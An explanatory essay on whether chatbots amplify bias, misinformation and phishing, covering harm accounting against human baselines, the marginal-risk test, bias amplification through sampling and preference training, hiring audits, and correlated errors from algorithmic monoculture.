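# How chatbots amplify bias, misinformation and phishing

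## Three harms and what it means to amplify them

Chatbots are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. Most current ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on a large language model ("model" for short), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A chatbot can repeat a prejudice from its training data, state a falsehood with confidence, or write a fraudulent email for a criminal. People did all of this long before chatbots existed, so chatbots amplify these harms only if they increase the total harm beyond what people would have caused without them.

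### How a chatbot produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many names after "My favourite city is", so two runs may give different answers.

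The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding replies that human raters prefer. They then add a chat interface, often web access, and filters that block some harmful requests and replies. A model can predict text well and please raters without telling the truth. A model that can write a polite payment reminder also has most of the skill needed to write a fake one.

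Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the developer can then reuse the weights for every conversation, paying only for the computing time each reply takes. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. At that rate, processing a 300-word letter of roughly 400 tokens as input costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Output tokens usually cost several times more, but writing the same letter would still cost a small fraction of a cent. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, though the steepest drops were recent and may not last.

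Before chatbots, an email program could already send one letter to a million addresses at almost no cost. Chatbots also make it inexpensive to write a different letter for each reader, write in another language, or answer a reader's reply.

### Bias, misinformation and phishing

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system describes or treats groups, or a systematic lean towards one view. A pattern of unfairness across thousands of decisions is not an accident, though a single unfair decision may be. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency, drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk, and its surveyors marked most Black neighbourhoods "hazardous".

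Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. In 1983 an Indian newspaper printed an anonymous letter claiming that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus. The KGB, the Soviet security service, was behind the story and promoted it around the world for years. The KGB was spreading disinformation and running an influence operation, which is an organised, covert effort to shift public opinion. A reader who believed the story and told a friend was spreading misinformation in good faith.

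Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money. In the mid-1990s fraudsters posed as staff of the internet provider America Online and asked subscribers for their passwords. Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to its recipient. Business email compromise is fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague, executive or supplier to obtain a payment or data. Between 2013 and 2015 a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, took more than $100 million from Google and Facebook without using a chatbot, by posing as one of their hardware suppliers.

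People use these words differently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 existing frameworks and found the same word used for different problems and different words used for the same problem. Its own scheme separates false information that an AI system produces inadvertently from deliberate disinformation, and lists fraud under its own heading.

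### Tool and unintended source

That scheme also sorts risks by who or what causes them and whether anyone intended the result. A chatbot can be a tool for someone who means harm, as when a fraudster uses it to draft messages to victims, or an unintended source of harm to ordinary users, as when a parent follows its wrong answer about a medicine dose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions. Phishing almost always involves the chatbot as a tool, while bias is mostly unintended and misinformation can arise either way.

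The two roles call for different comparisons. Without a chatbot, a fraudster would write the message by hand or pay someone to, while the parent would turn to a search engine, the leaflet in the box or a neighbour, any of which may also be wrong. Harm also grows differently in the two cases. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that accident risks, such as bad health advice, are likely to rise with the number of users. For deliberate misuse, the added harm depends on how much a criminal who already has one capable model gains from another. Williams and colleagues doubt the argument, which a company might make, that this gain is small. The criminal may not know about the more dangerous model, or may get more out of two models together than out of either alone.

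Unintended harm is also easier to overlook, since it may never produce an event that anyone reports. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that focusing on catastrophes and identifiable incidents draws attention away from harms that build up through daily use. Their position paper proposes mechanisms to investigate but does not measure harm.

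Some cases fit neither role neatly. A user may ask for an article in good faith, get one containing a false claim, and post it, and someone else may then use it in a smear. Slattery and colleagues put 21 per cent of the risks they coded in a category for causes that were ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and the system.

### Counting the harm

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep the different claims about amplification apart:

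total harm = items produced × chance that an item reaches someone × chance that it works × loss when it works

An item is one message, post, answer or judgement. It reaches someone when they see or hear it, which is called exposure. What "works" means depends on the harm. In phishing experiments, researchers usually report the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link, although someone who clicks has not yet lost anything. In persuasion experiments, they report the persuasive effect, the average change in stated attitude, usually in percentage points. A biased answer works when the user acts on it, for example by rejecting a job applicant.

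Amplification is this total divided by the human baseline, which is the harm that human-written content causes in the same setting. A ratio of 1 means no change. The units cancel, so both harms can be measured in lost votes or both in dollars. Because the four factors multiply, the ratio is also the product of four ratios, one for each factor, and a fall in one can cancel a large rise in another.

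Suppose a group posts false investment tips on a forum. Writing by hand, its members produce 1,000 posts a month, and the forum's front page has room for about 200 of them. With a chatbot they produce 100,000 posts a month, but the front page is no bigger. By luck or persistence, they get 210 posts onto it.

| Invented figures, per month | By hand | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Items produced | 1,000 | 100,000 |
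| Chance that an item reaches someone | 20% | 0.21% |
| Items that reach someone | 200 | 210 |
| Chance that it works | 5% | 5% |
| Loss when it works | $100 | $100 |
| Total harm | $1,000 | $1,050 |

Output has risen a hundredfold, but harm has risen by only 5 per cent. Suppose instead that the group sends emails, each to a different recipient, and that 20 per cent still get read. Total harm is then $100,000, a hundred times the baseline. Even if the chatbot's emails were only half as convincing as handwritten ones, harm would rise fiftyfold. We therefore can't infer much about harm from a rise in generated content without knowing how exposure changed. In influence campaigns, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so there is reason to expect a limit on exposure.

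The formula multiplies averages, so it is inaccurate when the factors are correlated, for example if the richest targets are also the hardest to fool. It also doesn't account for correlated error, where the same mistake appears in many places because they use the same or similar models.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a more elaborate version to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success, then compares the result with a baseline in which attackers made little or no use of AI. Attackers times attempts corresponds to items produced, and the probability of success covers both reaching the victim and fooling them. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios.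 No single factor dominated, and AI seemed to help with both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

These figures are estimates, not observations. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated values for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts did so at a larger scale. The human experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than for probabilities of success, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

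A ratio can also mislead about importance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a fraud that costs $1 billion a year adds $50 million if it grows by 5 per cent, while one that costs $1,000 adds only $99,000 if it grows a hundredfold. The ratio shows whether chatbots have changed anything, but judging whether the change matters also requires the absolute difference.

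### Scale and speed

Scale means more items. Speed can mean either that a system replies faster within a conversation or that content appears sooner after an event.

A bulk emailer can reach a million people but answer only a handful, while a telephone con artist replies instantly but to one victim at a time. A chatbot can reply within seconds in a great many conversations at once. In the formula, fast replies probably mostly affect the chance that a message works, because the chatbot can answer a doubt before the person walks away. They also raise the number of conversations that one operator can keep going. Fast replies make supervision difficult too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human checks are often impractical in chat applications with millions of users, because decisions happen too fast. Faster replies do involve a tradeoff, since reasoning systems, which work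 through intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems but use more computing power for each reply.

The delay between an event and the content about it also matters because in the first hours after an earthquake or a shooting, many people look for news and few reliable accounts exist. A false story that appears then can reach more readers and face less competition than it would a week later. People can already act quickly without chatbots. Fraudsters set up fake charity websites within days of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and anyone can type a one-line rumour in seconds. A chatbot saves time mainly on longer work, such as a full article, a convincing website or a translation into ten languages. Its training data also stops at some date, so it has no information about a new event until it searches the web or somebody supplies the details.

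### The marginal-risk test

The idea of measuring harm against a baseline has already come up in the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, which is the increase in risk from intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. By this standard, a harm counts against the technology only to the extent that it exceeds what existing tools and defences allow.

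The test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of this harm already occurs, and assesses how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then examines the evidence that the model adds to the harm, considers how easily defenders could respond, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties. Phishing shows why defences belong in the test. If an email filter blocks a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it, better prose doesn't help the attacker.

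Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. A 2023 study of spear phishing described the threat clearly but did not analyse whether generated messages could get past the protections in email services and operating systems. A 2023 study of disinformation showed that models make content cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of distribution (maintaining accounts, for instance), which is likely to outweigh the cost of writing. Because of these gaps, the studies by themselves do not establish an increase in risk, though the gaps do not show that the risk is small either. Using the test themselves, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in making sexual images of real people without their consent.

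Two years later, the test is in use, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which recommends the same comparison, notes that most current evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They designed it for deliberate misuse, so applying it to unintended harm requires replacing the attacker's existing tools in the comparison with the sources an ordinary user would have consulted instead.

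The best objection is that small increments add up. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can get any increase past the test by splitting it into smaller steps, and that several developers can do this at once. If ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk every month, the total rises by about 10 per cent a month and more than triples in a year, though no company takes more than a small step at a time. Williams and colleagues offer an analogy from liability law, in which a worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could say that its own conduct made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

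This objection holds when the baseline moves. If each new model only has to be no worse than the models already on sale, harm can rise without any single release failing the test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let total risk grow undetected. Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose safety policies in October 2025 allowed for some comparison with competitors' models.

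The reply is to keep the comparison but fix the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and recommends that developers state which they use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that companies or regulators should first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Against a fixed baseline, a year of small increases in risk adds up to one large increase. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that fixed standards could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but the objection is about who should bear the burden of caution and doesn't affect how risk is measured.

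The human baseline is fixed in the sense that it excludes all chatbots, not just the newest one. This also makes it harder to observe, because nobody can see how much fraud or false news people would produce today without chatbots. Researchers have to reconstruct that figure from older records, or run experiments in which some participants get human-written messages and others get generated ones.

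## When a model's output is more biased than its data

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from. This is a narrower idea than the human baseline, which compares a chatbot with people.

Suppose 60 per cent of the engineers in a model's training text are men, and the model writes 1,000 stories about engineers. If about 600 of the stories feature men, the model has reproduced the bias. If 900 do, it has amplified the bias, and if 500 do, it has removed it. A model can also introduce a bias that its data did not contain. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives the example of models that favour text written by language models over text written by people, a preference that the training data probably cannot explain.

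Faithful reproduction can still increase total harm, because a chatbot may repeat the same prejudice in far more conversations than any one person could.

### The usual measure

The measure comes from research on software that labels images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. For each activity they calculated a bias score, here for women:

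bias score = images showing a woman ÷ (images showing a woman + images showing a man)

bias amplification = bias score in the outputs − bias score in the training data

Women did the cooking in about 66 per cent of the training images of cooking, but when the trained system labelled new images, it put a woman in that role 84 per cent of the time. For serving, the share of women rose from 60 per cent in the training images to 88 per cent in the system's labels.

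These were among the worst cases. Across all 212 activities, the model amplified the training data's gender bias by an average of 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities where one gender made up more than 70 per cent of the training images. Zhao and colleagues then forced the system to keep its gender proportions close to those of the training data, which cut the average amplification by 40 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

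Measuring bias amplification requires access to the training data, which the companies behind the leading chatbots rarely publish. Most audits therefore compare outputs with something else, such as official labour statistics or the decisions of human employers. These comparisons are useful, but they can't show that a model is more biased than its data. If a chatbot depicts a workforce that differs from the real one, the training text may already have misrepresented the real one by just as much.

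### Choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60 per cent and "she" 40 per cent at some point in a sentence. If the software always picks the most likely token, it writes "he" every time. This choice amplifies the bias even if the model has learned the proportions in its data perfectly.

Always choosing the most likely label gets more labels right than choosing each label as often as it is correct. If "he" is correct in 60 per cent of cases and nothing in the context helps, always guessing "he" is right 60 per cent of the time. Guessing "he" in only 60 per cent of cases is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who wants as many correct labels as possible will therefore tend to get a system that uses the most common label too often.

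### Sampling temperature

A setting called temperature (T) controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of an option = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the exponent is 2, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 and 0.4 becomes 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives about 69 per cent and 31 per cent.

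| Temperature | A 60/40 split becomes | A 90/10 split becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55/45 | 75/25 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| 0.25 | 84/16 | almost 100/0 |
| close to 0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Lowering the temperature shrinks small minorities the most, relative to their original share. At a temperature of 0.5, a group with a 40 per cent share loses about a quarter of it, while a group with a 10 per cent share loses nearly nine tenths. The formula applies to one token at a time, so the effect on a whole story depends on where in the text the model settles details such as the hero's gender. Lowering the temperature never changes which option is most likely, so it can enlarge a majority of men but can't turn it into a majority of women.

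### Training on human ratings

Post-training can have the same effect inside the model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate answers prefer typical text, meaning text to which a base model (one fresh from pre-training) gives a high probability. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 when measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

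Post-training rewards answers that raters like, but it also penalises the model for moving too far from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, then among equally good answers the ideal result of training is:

new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula with 1 + α/β in place of 1/T. If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2, and a 60/40 split becomes 69/31 without any change to the temperature setting.

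When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept giving the same few answers, such as California and Texas. When they asked for several answers with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large public collection of training text. The models had apparently retained this wider spread through training, but ordinary requests no longer produced it.

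Improving the reward model, the program that predicts raters' preferences during training, would not necessarily solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that the standard training method can push a majority preference to 100 per cent and a minority preference to zero even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Real reward models also add their own errors. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), superficial features of an answer had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models but −0.12 with those of people, so the reward models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

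Turning up the temperature may not restore the lost variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models still produced similar stories at high temperatures, and they trace part of the problem to the fixed templates that mark the turns of a chat. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that located the loss in the stage where models learn from preferences. After that stage, repeated answers to 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test all had the same meaning. The questions in that test are factual, however, so users may want a single answer. The loss of variety becomes a bias between groups when the typical answer favours one of them.

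Models also don't inevitably narrow the range of answers people give. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, divided by the same chance among people. A score above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. If people split 60/40 between two answers and a model always gives the more common one, it scores 1.9 (1 ÷ 0.52). Three of the four small models tested on survey questions had typical scores between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks, scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. With enough further training on human answers, all four models scored close to 1 on the survey questions.

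### Outputs that return as training data

People post what chatbots write, and developers collect text from the internet to train new models. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied how this cycle affects bias in *Data Feedback Loops*. In their simplest example, a dataset contains pictures of female healthcare workers, 67 per cent labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likeliest label labels every new picture "nurse". If people post enough of these pictures to double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises to 83 per cent, and the next model trains on this more biased data. A model that picks each label as often as it appears in the data labels about two thirds of the new pictures "nurse", so the share stays at 67 per cent.

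In the full version, people also keep adding data of their own. Each round brings m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and then a new model trains on everything so far. Let δ be the largest gap between a model's bias and that of its training data. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then however many rounds follow:

total bias amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

When models label 80 per cent of the new data, the multiplier is 5, so a model that is 1 point off can drift by at most 5 points. When they label half, the multiplier is 2 and the drift is at most 2 points. Faithful sampling, which keeps δ small, and a steady supply of human data both limit this drift.

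Taori and Hashimoto tested this in three settings. An image classifier trained on data that was half dogs drifted by only 0.8 points over about 90 rounds when 80 per cent of the data was model-labelled, and by 0.3 points when half was. The bias was much larger with the activity images that Zhao and colleagues had used. In activities with a female majority, women made up 70 per cent of the people in the data, but the first model already labelled 90 per cent as women. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97 per cent when most of the data was model-labelled and 95 per cent when half was.

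For language, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences. One version sampled from the likelier tokens, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. Human text averaged 0.1 per completion. Over the rounds of feedback, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The human data was 23 per cent toxic, while both versions started at about 14.5 per cent. The sampling version stayed there, and the beam search version fell to 11.5 per cent. With beam search, feedback therefore widened the first model's gap from its data on both measures, though for toxicity the change was an improvement.

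The set-up assumes that people post every output, that only one model is in use, and that what people write never changes. Real users throw away answers they dislike, which could weaken or strengthen the cycle, depending on their tastes. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that biases do compound this way, making each generation of models more biased than the last. Audits of models released over several years give reason to doubt that this holds in general.

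### Imaginary workers

Asking a chatbot to invent people directly shows its defaults. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, with no instructions about diversity. They then compared the profiles with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

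For gender, the outputs looked much like the 100/0 case. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99 per cent of workers the same gender and Gemini 89 per cent. Race was also more uniform than in reality, though less so for Gemini. Gemini's overall racial spread nearly matched the official figures, but it still made 99.9 per cent of housekeepers Hispanic.

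Sharpening explains only part of this, because it cannot change which gender is in the majority. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model's majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those 27, the model showed a male-dominated job as mostly female. Women make up 23 per cent of US chefs, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini made 85 per cent of its software developers women, compared with 20 per cent in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that the models' developers overcorrected when trying to increase diversity. Training text that describes occupations differently from the official statistics could also contribute.

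A curve fitted to each group's share in the outputs against its real share across occupations separates these patterns. A uniform shift means that the models add or remove a group everywhere, while a slope steeper than 1 means that they exaggerate differences between occupations. The models shifted the shares of Asian and Hispanic workers upward and also exaggerated how much those shares differ between occupations. Black workers were scarce in the outputs for all but a few jobs, such as security guard, and their average share was about 9 points too low. A measure of exaggeration alone would have scored this as a reduction in stereotyping.

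The pay gap between men and women was smaller in the models' output than in the labour market. In the occupations with enough data, men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, while three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries.

Age is a clearer benchmark than most traits because women and men in the US workforce do not differ systematically in age. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less relevant experience. When it scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Among the youngest applicants, though, women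 scored higher than men.

Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification, which it is relative to the census but may not be relative to the training data. They also found that women look younger than men across the internet, by 6.5 years in pictures of celebrities on the film site IMDb and by 3.3 years on Wikipedia. Celebrities aren't typical workers, so these figures can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's 1.6-year gap, but a model could have learned this bias from the internet without adding to it.

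### Ranking job applicants

Hiring has an unusually good baseline for human bias, because economists have spent decades sending employers matched applications that differ only in the name. In one US field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names less often than those with distinctively White names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points overall, or 1.6 points when comparing applications to the same employer.

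Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the design with 14 language models in place of the employers. At temperature zero, each model processed 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name, and answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone screening. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. That is larger than the same-employer gap in the human study but almost exactly equal to the overall gap, so it is hard to call the model more biased than human recruiters. The model gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In the rest, it answered yes for only the White applicant 953 times and for only the Black applicant 443 times.

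Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear racial gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap on race or gender, which makes it less biased on this test than the employers in the field experiment. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in post-training. That is plausible, but only one of the models they tested dates from before 2024.

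In these results, bias neither rises with every generation of models nor falls steadily. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which examined how models treat politicians, countries and companies, found somewhat less bias after instruction training. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones, and newer versions of Alibaba's Qwen showed slightly more than older ones of the same size.

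Hiring results also depend on what the model is asked to produce. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as better qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. Some models offered women around 89 cents for each dollar they offered men.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller pay gap in the same direction. They gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. Acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, every model estimated higher average pay for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. Part of the gap came from words such as "understanding" in the female versions and "technical" in the male ones. When the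 researchers kept the wording constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert.

Averages over a whole race or gender can hide a penalty on a smaller group within it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises an audit by An and colleagues of more than 360,000 résumés, in which models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Bias also varies with the type of tool. The same paper describes a test in which embedding models (which convert text to numbers so that software can search it) favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons.

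Signs of identity other than names can also produce bias, which a test using only names would miss. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Training on human feedback hid this prejudice without removing it. Keita and colleagues also cite a study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by as much as 12 points.

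### When the difference is real

A chatbot that says 23 per cent of US chefs are women is correct, so it is not biased and its bias amplification is zero. If it said 50 per cent to avoid a stereotype, it would be wrong. Google's image generator made a similar mistake in 2024 when it produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers.

Suppose a restaurant asks a chatbot to rank applicants, and the model marks a woman down because most chefs are men. The statistic is true, but it is almost no help in predicting whether this applicant can cook, especially once the model has her employment record. Two people with the same record get different scores because of their gender, which is bias in the sense of treating groups differently, even if the model's skew exactly matches its data.

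Bias in pay estimates is harder to judge, because a question about salary can be a request for either a forecast or a recommendation. Male software developers in the United States earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, according to the figures van der Linden and colleagues used. A good forecast of what a particular woman will be offered may have to account for discrimination by employers. If an employer uses that forecast to set her salary, the discrimination continues. The equal salaries in the imaginary profiles therefore did not match the labour market, though equal pay for equal records would be right in a job offer. If auditors ask a model to "estimate a salary" without giving a purpose, they can show that gender changed the answer, but not whether the answer was a bad forecast.

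The defense sometimes made of a stereotype, that it became common because it is accurate, can at least be tested when the stereotype is about averages. The age gap fails this test, because the women in ChatGPT's résumés were younger than the men and the census does not support that difference. Even where an average difference is real, a chatbot can mislead by mentioning it only when asked about one particular group. Each answer would be true, so comparing its figures with official ones would not reveal the problem.

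## When many people rely on the same biased model

A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one company, but a model with the same bias may screen applicants for thousands of companies, so its mistakes can affect the same person repeatedly. People who work with the model may also adopt its bias and apply it to decisions they make without it.

### Five employers, one model

Suppose 10,000 qualified applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30 per cent of them. If the employers judge applicants independently, about 24 people (0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent) will be rejected by all five. If the employers all use one model in the same way, they will all reject the same 3,000 people.

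This is correlated error, and it doesn't show up in averages. Each employer still rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants, and the average applicant still gets 3.5 interviews, so an audit of any one employer would find no change. Multiplying the number of rejections by an average loss would also give the same total harm as before. But an applicant needs only one job offer to have work, so the fifth rejection can do far more harm than the first.

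Human recruiters aren't fully independent either, since they look for the same degrees and often share the same prejudices. A simple way to model this is to assume that a share c of applicants get the same verdict from everyone, while the employers judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two employers' verdicts is then c, and:

share rejected by all five = c × 30% + (1 − c) × 0.24%

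Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the share to 3.2 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 15 per cent. If human recruiters' verdicts correlate at 0.1, moving to a single model increases complete exclusion about ninefold. The increase would be 120-fold if the recruiters' verdicts were completely independent.

Sharing a model can also widen the gap between groups in how many people every employer rejects. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 40 per cent of qualified women and 30 per cent of qualified men. If they judge independently, all five reject 1.0 per cent of the women and 0.24 per cent of the men, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. If they all follow one model's decisions, all five reject 40 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men, a gap of 10 points, although no employer has become more biased.

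### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do damage even without a sudden failure of this kind. Decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker it replaces.

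An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each have one post to fill from the same three applicants, one good and two poor. Each firm's recruiter independently ranks the good applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The firm that chooses first hires her 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter ranks her above the remaining poor applicant 70 per cent of the time (the 60 per cent when she is ranked first, plus half of the 20 per cent when she is ranked second). One firm or the other therefore hires her 88 per cent of the time (60 + 40 × 0.7).

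Now both firms switch to an algorithm that ranks her first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 15 per cent. It is better than either recruiter, but the second firm now takes the next name on the same list instead of making its own judgement. One of the firms hires her only if she is in the top two, which happens 85 per cent of the time. Yet if each firm is equally likely to choose first, neither has a reason to switch back, because each does better with the algorithm whatever the other uses.

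A much better single algorithm would reverse this result. If it put the good applicant in the top two 95 per cent of the time, the firms would hire her more often than before. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) accept in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information if the single algorithm is only about as good as each alternative.

Hedden and Raghavan are less convinced that monoculture raises the risk of exclusion. They quote Bommasani and colleagues, who use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the same people getting the same result from every decision-maker, and who fear that it will "institutionalize systemic exclusion". One reason for doubt is that the five-employer example sets no limit on interviews. If every employer has a post to fill and one model rejects the same people everywhere, the employers still have to hire somebody, so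 the number of people in work may hardly change. Monoculture then affects who is left out and whether the same people are left out each time.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is also fairly reassuring. It calculates the largest possible loss of total welfare in one model of a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. However, total welfare can stay high even when some people do badly, and the paper leaves other models of monoculture for future work.

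### How often different models make the same mistake

Employers could avoid monoculture by choosing different models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random wrong answers. On a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models gave the same answer to 42 per cent of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

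Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying an accurate model from a different company may therefore provide less independence than a buyer would expect.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people may fall for it too. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Random guessing is also a weak comparison, because people don't make mistakes at random.

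More recent tests found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

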